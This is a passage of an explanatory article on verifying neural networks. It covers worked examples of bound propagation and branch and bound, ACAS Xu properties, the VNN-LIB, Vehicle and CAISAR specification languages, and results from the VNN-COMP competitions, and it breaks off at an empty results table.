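# Programming-language research and the verification of neural networks: semantics, types and proofs for learned code

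## What it means to verify a neural network, and how that differs from verifying a program

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot check every input in even a small region, because a network takes vectors of real numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or speeds and angles) and the region contains infinitely many of them. This is a practical concern because Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could change an accurate classifier's answer, and engineers have since proposed using networks in aircraft, cars and power grids.

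A neural network is a program in the sense that a computer runs it to turn inputs into outputs. People choose its layout, and training sets its numbers. *Learned code* here means a trained network regarded as a program, not source code written by a language model. Computer scientists have been proving things about programs for more than fifty years, but most of their methods do not carry over to neural networks, at least not directly.

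### Proving an ordinary program correct

A proof about a program needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. It also needs a semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct in the programming language does, so that a program text has exactly one meaning. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to combine the two in proofs. Their specifications consist of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes.

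A loop can find the largest number in a list by setting a variable m to the first element, then going through the rest in order and copying an element into m whenever it is larger than m. The precondition is that the list has at least one element, and the postcondition is that m is the largest of them. The proof relies on a loop invariant, the statement that after i elements, m is the largest of those i. The proof must show that the invariant is true at the start, that one more pass keeps it true (with one case for each outcome of the comparison), and that at the end of the list it amounts to the postcondition. Every construct has its own proof rule, so the proof has the same structure as the program. The invariant is also why the programmer wrote the loop that way.

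No single entry in a weight matrix has a reason of its own, because training adjusted the entries together to reduce an error measured on examples. A person can follow the computation layer by layer, but nobody can state what each layer is supposed to achieve. It is therefore unclear what an assertion placed after the third layer, for example, should claim about a particular neuron. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first solvers built for networks, describes reasoning by hand about large networks as impossible because people cannot make sense of their structure.

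Networks are simpler than programs in some respects. The usual kind has no loops, pointers or recursion, and its semantics fits on one line. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) explain the contrast in terms of reachability, which asks whether some valid input leads to a given kind of output. The difficulty in a conventional program is how long the path to that output may be, whereas in a network the number of layers limits the path in advance and the difficulty comes from the size of a continuous space of values. Much early work therefore left program proofs aside and, as *DeepSafe* (2017) recounts, translated networks into problems for existing solvers. These were either linear programming solvers, which handle systems of linear inequalities, or SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic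 in it.

### The standard problem

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, each from the one before. Write v₀ for the input vector x. Each hidden layer i has a weight matrix Wᵢ and a bias vector bᵢ, and computes

vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), applied to each entry separately. It passes a positive number through unchanged (the neuron is then *active*) and replaces a negative one with zero (*inactive*). The last layer commonly applies its weights and biases without the ReLU. The whole network is then a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ, made of flat pieces joined where some neuron switches between active and inactive.

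The specification keeps the two halves that Floyd and Hoare gave it. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set it out, there is a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, both usually linear inequalities, and the verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in ℝᵐ, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

A *verifier* is a tool that either proves such a property or finds a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The formula refers only to the network's inputs and outputs. It contains no intermediate assertions because nobody has any to supply.

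The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system as a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified avionics hardware, and they trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement that needs less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the intruding aircraft, the angle θ at which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the drone's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers, with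 300 ReLU neurons in total.

Property 3 states that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In the exact version that Katz and colleagues checked, P is the conjunction of

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 (feet)
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 (radians, so ψ is close to a half-turn)
- own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960 (feet per second)

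and Q is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. They examined 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another minute. The property held on all 42, after a little under eight hours of computing. That is a real proof over infinitely many encounters. It is also a narrow one: at those speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second.

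In the same study, Property 8 produced a counterexample, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. This confirmed a fault already suspected from simulations. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable. So a counterexample can reveal either a fault in the network or a wrong choice of property.

ACAS Xu is unusual in that engineers could say what they wanted in terms of distances and speeds. For images nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and the standard substitute is *local robustness*: small changes to a given input x̂ should make only a small difference to the output. In the form that Cordeiro and colleagues give,

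for every x, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures the size of a vector. For classifiers a common variant requires the predicted class to stay the same, and the choice between such definitions has consequences of its own. Katz and colleagues tested the class version at five points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point a counterexample turned up at a radius of 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the true limit lies somewhere between. At another, the proof for a radius of 0.01 took six seconds and the proof for 0.1 took about four hours.

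### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how verifiers arrive at such answers. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A person sees quickly that one of the two neurons is always zero, so that y is just the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. (Katz and colleagues use this same network as their running example. They describe its output as identical to its input, which by their own equations is true only when x is not negative.)

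A verifier has to get there by calculation. The cheapest method is *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the values cannot exceed. In its simplest form the limits are plain intervals. Since x lies in [−1, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 1]. Since −x also lies in [−1, 1], so does h₂. Adding the two intervals puts y in [0, 2], and as 2 is greater than 1.5 the method has proved nothing. It has not found a counterexample either, because no input gives y = 2. That would need both neurons to equal 1, and hence x to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval for each neuron is correct taken alone, but the calculation has dropped the connection between them. (The leading verifiers use linear relaxations, which keep some of that connection.)

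The remedy is to split the problem at x = 0, where both neurons switch, and compute the intervals again on each side.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y | Is y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | undecided |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | proved |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | proved |

The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds. This method, called *branch and bound*, splits a query into cases, computes bounds for each, and keeps splitting the undecided ones until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the case [0, 1] would have stayed undecided, and trying x = 1 would have refuted the property.

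A verifier is *sound* if every property it proves is true. Interval bounds are sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because the computed interval always contains every value the network can produce. A verifier is *complete* if it can prove every true property of the networks it accepts. Interval bounds alone are not complete, since they could not prove y ≤ 1.5 in the example. Splitting into cases makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Once every neuron is either active or inactive throughout a case, the network is linear there, and a linear programming solver can decide the case exactly.

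Verification tools differ in both soundness and completeness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant called SuperSimple, which is incomplete by design. It searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither works. Another entrant, SobolBox, uses sampled and optimised points to decide whether a violation is possible, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

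### Why the cases multiply

One split was enough for two neurons because both switched at the same point. In general, each ReLU may be active or inactive independently of the others, so a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

General-purpose solvers ran into this problem early. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the optimiser Gurobi answered three and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight. It treats ReLU as a basic constraint and lets a neuron's input and output violate it temporarily during the search, splitting on that neuron only after repeated attempts to fix the violation have failed. It also tightens bounds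 as it searches, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Property 3 took 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or 1,240 per network on average, far fewer than 10⁹⁰.

A method that is fast every time is unlikely, however. Katz and colleagues claimed that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a way of finding them that is fast in all cases. Strictly, the claim is about the search for a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that one input, but there may be no comparably short proof that none exists.

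The claim was right, but its proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange filled. To show that counterexamples are quick to check, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. They did not show that a network with a counterexample always has one of manageable length (a real number can have endless digits). Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron is on. This leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, and the argument also shows that if a counterexample exists, there is one of bounded length.

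The other half of the proof shows that the search is at least as hard as 3SAT, the classic puzzle of choosing true or false for each variable so that every one of a list of three-part clauses has at least one true part. Network inputs play the role of the variables, so something has to force each input to be 0 or 1. The component in the original proof let other values through. The replacement computes

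ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Apart from a shift it is the two-neuron network above: the pair of neurons that made interval bounds fail is also enough to encode a yes-or-no choice, and a few hundred such choices make a hard puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, but they don't show how hard it is to verify the networks that people actually train.

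### From PyTorch to a verdict

In practice a query reaches a verifier through a short chain of files. An engineer trains the network in a framework such as PyTorch and exports it to ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format, which stores the network as a graph of operations together with its weights. The property goes into a separate file in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries. For the two-neuron network, the body of a query in the current version of the language would look like this:

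```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last line reverses the inequality in the property y ≤ 1.5 because, by the usual convention, the file describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for one. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. The answer "sat" means that the property is false, and the verifier also returns an input that violates it. A verifier may also stop without an answer or run out of time.

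The query file contains no weights, and the name f in it is only a label that the user ties to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this separation is deliberate. A query for an ordinary SMT solver contains the whole problem, whereas VNN-LIB keeps the network separate so that the verifier can check the same model file that people deploy instead of a copy rewritten as logic. As a result, the meaning of a query depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and the ONNX format still lacks a formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues add that export is itself a translation, so the verifier proves something about the exported function f\* and not about the original f.

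VNN-COMP, the yearly contest of verifiers, has used this chain since its early editions. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers rerun every reported counterexample in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. In 2026 thirteen tools competed on up to 3,618 instances. Of these, 186 still came from ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, had 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. This is the same method as the two-neuron calculation, with sharper bounds and far more cases.

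### Where the gap might lie

Researchers disagree about which part of neural network verification most needs work. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has neglected programming languages and needs a way to write one specification that training, verification and the surrounding system can all use. Solver builders tend to see a lack of solving power, since even a clear query is of little use if the verifier runs out of time on it. Some researchers would define the network inside a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs that a small kernel checks, so that the network, the property and the proof share one language. Others want proofs to cover the code itself, because many proofs assume real-number arithmetic while computers run finite-precision code. Still others think the deepest problem is specification, because outside a few cases like ACAS Xu nobody has managed to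 state what a correct network would do.

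## The view that the gap is one of language design

People train neural networks with one set of tools and verify them with another, and no common language connects the two. Cordeiro and colleagues argued at the European Symposium on Programming (ESOP) in 2025 that this is a fundamental obstacle. An engineer who wants a robust image classifier usually uses adversarial training, which looks for the worst small change to each training image and trains the network on the result. The engineer expresses the goal as a loss function, a number to be minimized during training, and then writes a query for a verifier in a different format. Nothing checks that the two express the same property.

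Researchers have found mismatches between the training objective and the verification query even for robustness. Suppose training penalises any change of predicted class, while the query requires that no score change by more than 0.1. If a small change to an image moves the scores for two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the predicted class stays the same but the query fails. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) satisfies the query but changes the class. A network can therefore meet its training objective and still lack the property being verified.

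The verifier also checks a different network from the one people run, because it works on an exported copy and usually treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues want a compiler to turn a single specification into both the loss function and the verifier's query, with a guarantee that extends to the code people run.

Verifying a neural network requires a specification, even though people turn to machine learning when they have examples but no algorithm. Examples are not enough to define a property such as robustness, which covers every input near a given one. Almost none of those inputs are in the training data, so somebody has to write the property down.

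The paper's eleven authors include developers of two specification languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, so it is partly a case for their own work. But they also include developers of the verifier Marabou, whom one might have expected to ask for faster solvers instead.

### An earlier version of the argument

In a three-page invited talk, *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) had already called for programming-language support. They doubted that the usual methods would work on neural networks, partly because of the networks' size. Their example was a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the classifier has 101,770 parameters, and each pixel occurs at least 1,280 times in the query for an SMT solver. They expected this query to overwhelm any such solver.

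They also thought networks had an advantage over ordinary programs, because many different sets of weights give acceptable accuracy. If a network fails verification, engineers can shrink it, simplify its activation functions or retrain it with the property in the loss function, and try again. Komendantskaya and colleagues called this cycle *continuous verification*.

They proposed to state the goal of the cycle as a refinement type, a type restricted by a logical condition. The positive real numbers are a simple example: x : ℝ {x > 0}. Robustness around an image x̂ whose correct answer is ŷ becomes the type of the network itself:

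f : (x : ℝⁿ {‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ {y = ŷ}).

In words, f takes any x within ε of x̂ and returns ŷ. Some functional languages, such as F\* and Liquid Haskell, pass such conditions to an SMT solver, so checking the type amounts to verifying the network. If the check fails, the task is to find another function that has the type. Programming-language researchers already called this type-driven program synthesis, and on this view training is one way to do it.

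The worry about size is now somewhat less serious. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) say in *Vehicle* that specialised verifiers can handle networks of up to millions of neurons. Solver builders achieved that, not language designers. The ESOP paper calls for the other half of the 2020 proposal, a language in which one property governs both training and verification.

### Five features, and no tool with all of them

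Cordeiro and colleagues list five features that verification needs from its languages, including rigorous semantics. Version 1.0 of the query language VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or semantics, and the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues have since given VNN-LIB a formal syntax, type system and semantics in version 2.0, but ONNX still has no formal semantics.

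A specification language could also help bridge the *embedding gap*, the missing link between a property stated in the terms of the problem and one stated over the network's vectors. Engineers think in metres or yes-or-no answers, whereas networks take scaled real numbers. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", an exact query needs the condition "x = 0 or x = 1". Every "or" adds greatly to the verifier's work, so people commonly write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The verifier then has to consider values such as 0.97, which represent neither answer.

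The *implementation gap* is the difference between the verified network and the code that runs. For example, the order of floating-point additions can change the result, and an ONNX file does not fix that order. The remaining features are certificates and support for training a network towards its specification. A certificate is evidence that a simpler program can check, so users need not trust a large verifier.

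Cordeiro and colleagues rate existing tools as follows, with a tick even for a partial solution.

| Tool | Semantics | Embedding gap | Implementation gap | Certificates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| CAISAR | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| α,β-CROWN | – | – | – | – | – |
| Marabou | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| QEBVerif and Aster (for networks with low-precision numbers) | – | – | ✓ | – | – |
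| CBMC and ESBMC (for ordinary software) | ✓ | – | ✓ | general-purpose proofs | – |

No tool has all five ticks, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, has none. Some of the ratings are debatable. Marabou has a tick for the implementation gap, although the same paper lists it among the verifiers that work with real numbers. CAISAR has no tick for the embedding gap, but its developers have since described a way to bridge it.

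### Robustness on MNIST, in a few lines

A robustness query in VNN-LIB 1.0 has a separate variable for each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the query needs 784 lower and 784 upper bounds, followed by conditions on the ten scores. Whoever writes the query also has to negate the property by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues put the full text for one image at a couple of thousand lines, and each further image needs another query.

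The format also has no way to refer to a dataset. Local robustness concerns the region around one known example, so a useful specification has to quantify over every image in a collection.

Vehicle is a functional language, which means that its programs consist of function definitions. It is also *higher-order* (functions can take other functions as arguments) and *dependently typed* (types can mention values, such as the dimensions of an array). In Vehicle's 2025 syntax, robustness for a whole dataset looks like this:

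```
type Label = Index 10
type Image = Tensor Rat [28, 28]

@network
classify : Image -> Tensor Rat [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Rat

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

small : Image -> Bool
small p = forall i j . -epsilon <= p ! i ! j <= epsilon

picks : Image -> Label -> Bool
picks x k = forall j . j != k => classify x ! k > classify x ! j

robustAt : Image -> Label -> Bool
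robustAt x k = forall p .
  small p and valid (x + p) => picks (x + p) k

@parameter(infer=True)
count : Nat

@dataset
digits : Tensor Image [count]

@dataset
answers : Tensor Label [count]

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [count]
robust = foreach i . robustAt (digits ! i) (answers ! i)
```

`Rat` is the type of rational numbers, and `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row i and column j. The definition of `robustAt` is close to how a person would explain the property: for every perturbation p, if p is small and the changed image is still valid, the network picks label k. Lines that begin with @ mark external inputs or properties that need proof. The specification gives only the types of the network, the dataset and epsilon, and the user supplies the files and values when running the compiler. `valid` and `picks` can be reused in other specifications.

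Vehicle's type checker catches mistakes before any verifier runs. A label is one of ten indices and an image is a 28-by-28 array, so the compiler rejects a specification that confuses them. The example printed in the ESOP paper declares a function that takes an image and then a label, but a few lines later gives it the label first. Vehicle would reject that line, whereas a VNN-LIB 1.0 query contains only numbers, so it has no distinct types to compare.

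CAISAR takes its language from WhyML, the specification language of Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. *CAISAR* (2022) justifies the choice on the grounds that WhyML checks types before anything runs and that its programs have a sound meaning as logical propositions. The CAISAR version of the MNIST specification is about as short as the Vehicle one and also loads the network and the dataset from files. But WhyML lacks dependent types, so the length of a vector goes into the formula instead of its type, and an author who leaves it out gets no type error. The specification requires that, for every vector p, *if* p has the same length as the original image, is valid and is close to that image, then the network gives the right label.

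### What the two compilers do

Vehicle and CAISAR both let people write in the units of the problem, but they get from there to a query by different routes. Vehicle rewrites the formula. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a network that steers a car in a cross-wind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, a and b, which give the car's distance from the centre of the road in metres. The specification says that if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the output y must satisfy

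−1.25 < y + 2a − b < 1.25.

The network takes inputs scaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1], so x₀ = (a + 4)/8 and x₁ = (b + 4)/8. The compiler solves for a and b and substitutes. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 2a − b becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. A counterexample can violate either side of the inequality, so there are two queries, y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 and y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25. These queries are no longer in metres, so if Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back.

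CAISAR changes the network instead. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) show this in *The CAISAR Platform* on the first ACAS Xu property, which requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The network outputs scaled scores, so a query prepared by hand has to give the limit as about 3.991. CAISAR adds the scaling to the network as extra ONNX operations at both ends, so the limit stays at 1,500. It can merge several networks into one graph in the same way, which lets an unmodified verifier work on properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. However, the merged graph is no longer the file that people deploy. VNN-LIB 2.0 provides an alternative to merging because its queries can declare several networks.

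| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Marabou | nine, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT and the SMT solver Z3 |
| Models | neural networks | also support vector machines and boosted trees |
| Several networks in one property | yes | yes |
| Loss functions for training | yes | no |
| Array sizes | part of the type | conditions in the formula |
| Cannot handle | non-linear constraints; "for every x there is a y" | "for every x there is a y"; vectors of unknown length |

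When Vehicle's compiler cannot compile a specification, it reruns the type checker under different rules, which track where an expression stops being linear, and uses the result to report the cause. This is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

The 2025 version of Vehicle, described in the ESOP paper, exported specifications to only one proof assistant, Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

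### Two roadmaps

Cordeiro and colleagues describe two ways of getting all five features. Their ideal is a single dependently typed language for the training procedure, the network, the data and the properties. Proofs in such a language are themselves programs, so the type checker would replace the separate certificate checker. The implementation gap would close because the type checker would reject a floating-point implementation of a specification that assumes real numbers. Training would mean generating code from a specification, which they consider much easier than checking existing code. TorchLean, a later project, takes a similar approach by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean.

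They acknowledge that fast numerical libraries such as XLA and OpenBLAS would break the guarantee unless somebody verified them or generated replacements. They also acknowledge that the embedding gap would not really disappear, since the proof work would move into the functions that convert between types. Their claim about training looks optimistic. Differentiable logic, which Vehicle uses to turn a specification into a loss function, does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the specification, and Daggitt and colleagues call that an open problem. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) addresses the related question of when a low loss implies that the property holds.

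The alternative is to keep one expressive specification language but leave training and verification to existing tools, each behind a formal interface. A tool's developers would state exactly what it accepts and what it guarantees, and ideally the tool would return a certificate with each result. The compiler could then use any tool that meets the description. Cordeiro and colleagues think this is more realistic in the short term because existing training frameworks and verifiers have a large head start, and few people would abandon them for a new language. Checking complicated type-based specifications efficiently is also still difficult. They add that industry has for decades used languages such as SPARK and JML to build critical software from separately specified parts.

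By the paper's own rating, though, formal interfaces would deliver only four of the five features. They would not address the implementation gap, a serious omission given the paper's call to verify "the actual programs, and not their idealised descriptions".

### Does a better language prove anything new?

Vehicle proves nothing about a single network that could not be proved before. Daggitt and colleagues say that it does not widen the class of properties that Marabou can verify. A patient person could have written by hand every query it produces.

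CAISAR's results show that stating a property may help little if no solver can settle it. Alberti and colleagues gave each verifier an hour to prove a property of two networks in sequence. PyRAT and nnenum timed out, and maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, failed to prove it. Every verifier timed out on a property comparing the outputs of two networks. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT proved six of ten properties in their usual scaled form. Having CAISAR add the scaling to the network was more convenient, but PyRAT then proved only two.

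One reply is that the same objection applies to every high-level programming language. People could write machine code directly, but they use compilers because they make fewer mistakes that way. In verification, a mistake in the query can silently produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The Vehicle team has proved in Agda that the Vehicle compiler's translations into queries and loss functions are sound, a guarantee that hand-written queries lack. It is harder to judge how much this helps in practice, because the papers on Vehicle and CAISAR do not measure how often hand-written queries are wrong.

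A common language also makes it easier to give one property to several verifiers. When Alberti and colleagues did so, maraboupy returned counterexamples to three rescaled ACAS Xu properties that should have had none. It also returned a counterexample to a property in its usual form, which Marabou itself proved. A difference between single and double precision may be part of the cause. Alberti and colleagues reported the inconsistency to the developers.

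A stronger reply concerns the system around the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues proved in all four proof assistants that the car in the cross-wind never leaves the road, however long it drives. Automated tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually cover only a limited time. The 2026 paper describes such guarantees as new but acknowledges that Teuber and colleagues had earlier obtained guarantees without a time limit by combining proofs from two tools on paper. Vehicle makes it possible to combine the proofs mechanically. The solver still proves only a linear property of the network, but that result can now be used in the proof of a larger theorem.

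Even then, Vehicle can check only what its language can express. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The safety condition limits the peak concentration after each dose, but the formula for the peak contains exponentials, which Vehicle cannot express. The team therefore computed upper and lower approximations separately and passed them in as constants. Which one to use depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it, and the paper's text reverses the two cases. For a drug that the body absorbs faster, the printed rule would make the estimated peak slightly too low, which is the unsafe direction. The error may exist only in the text, but Vehicle's compiler could not have caught it, because it treats the constants as ordinary numbers.

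## The view that the gap is one of solving power

Vehicle and CAISAR can turn a specification into queries, but a verifier still has to answer them in time, and many people who build verifiers see that as the main obstacle.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied some figures for this view when he proposed a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026. He trained six image classifiers with a method that aims for provable robustness, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each. According to the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 2,994 of the 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each.

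That is only 5%, but it is enough to leave unclear which network is more robust. Two of the classifiers sort small photographs into ten classes, and the queries allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range. The narrower network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.04%. The wider one was right more often (85.37%) but provably robust less often (60.28%). Queries timed out on 14.33% of the images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If all the timed-out properties were true, the wider network would be robust on 74.61% of the images and the narrower on 72.62%, which would reverse the order. Kaulen concludes that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish its guarantees with reasonable effort.

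### Bounds made of straight lines

Interval bounds failed on the two-neuron network because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same x. *Linear relaxation* keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of x instead of a pair of numbers.

As before, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂, with x between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove y ≤ 1.5. The graph of ReLU(x) is flat up to x = 0 and then rises to 1. A straight line from its left end, at height 0, to its right end, at height 1, never passes below the graph. This gives

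ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

Since −x also lies between −1 and 1, the same line with −x in place of x gives

ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

Adding the two cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property without a split, and the bound happens to be the true maximum.

In general, suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line is then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

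Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds ReLU(z) from below. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because it is either zero or equal to z throughout. In a deep network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the network's inputs are left. The largest value of the resulting formula is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

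Like intervals, such bounds are sound because they include every value that the network can produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition formally: a layer f must map every member of γ(a) into γ(f#(a)), where a is a description of a set, γ(a) is the set itself, and f# is the approximate version of f. If every value in the final set satisfies the property, so does every output of the network.

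The verifiers PyRAT and CORA meet this condition with *zonotopes*, which write each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Calling the input e₀, the two-neuron network becomes

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₀ + 0.25e₁
h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₀ + 0.25e₂
y = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂.

Each ReLU adds one new unknown for its approximation error. The shared e₀ cancels, so y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. Zonotopes pass through weights and biases without loss, so all the error comes from the activation functions.

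### How the leading verifier combines bounds with splitting

α,β-CROWN takes its name from two sets of numbers that it adjusts. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. In the two-neuron network the lower lines give

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, this proves only that y ≥ −1, while with equal slopes it proves that y ≥ 0, the true minimum. In a network with thousands of neurons, the best slopes aren't known in advance, so the verifier starts with a guess and improves it by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so stopping early makes the result less precise but not unsound.

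The β values matter once the verifier has split a query into cases. Take the case in which h₁ is active, so that h₁ = x. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, bound propagation would conclude that h₁ ≥ −1, because it ignores the condition x ≥ 0 that defines the case. The remedy is to subtract βx for some β ≥ 0. As βx cannot be negative in this case,

h₁ = x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x,

and β = 1 gives h₁ ≥ 0. Here the verifier could have shortened the range of x instead. But a split on a neuron deep in a network gives a condition on a complicated function of the inputs, which no change to the input ranges can express exactly. The β terms carry such conditions into the bound calculation, and gradient steps tune them along with the slopes.

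All of this is matrix arithmetic, and it is the same for every case, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. This is much faster than giving each case to a linear programming solver. α,β-CROWN also adds *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that link several neurons, and for small networks it can pass the problem to the optimiser Gurobi. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers say that it more than halved the number of cases and the running time on queries about controller stability.

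NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows from SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It treats the state of each ReLU as such a value, with "active" as true. When bound propagation shows that a case contains no counterexample, NeuralSAT looks for the ReLU states that the proof depended on. For example, the case might have neurons 3 and 12 active and neuron 8 inactive, while the proof depended only on neurons 3 and 12. The solver then records a *clause* stating that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 12 both active, and it skips every later case in which they are, whatever the state of neuron 8. Plain branch and bound might repeat the same proof in many branches.

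NeuralSAT has the same overall design as SMT solvers such as Z3, which failed on ACAS Xu in the 2017 tests, but it settled 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances at VNN-COMP 2026. The largest difference is that NeuralSAT does the arithmetic with a method made for neural networks.

### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

The competition had 30 scored benchmarks. The 24 that received votes from at least half of the participants formed the regular track, with 3,373 instances, and the other six formed the extended track. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's, so the highest possible total in the regular track was 2,400.

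| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
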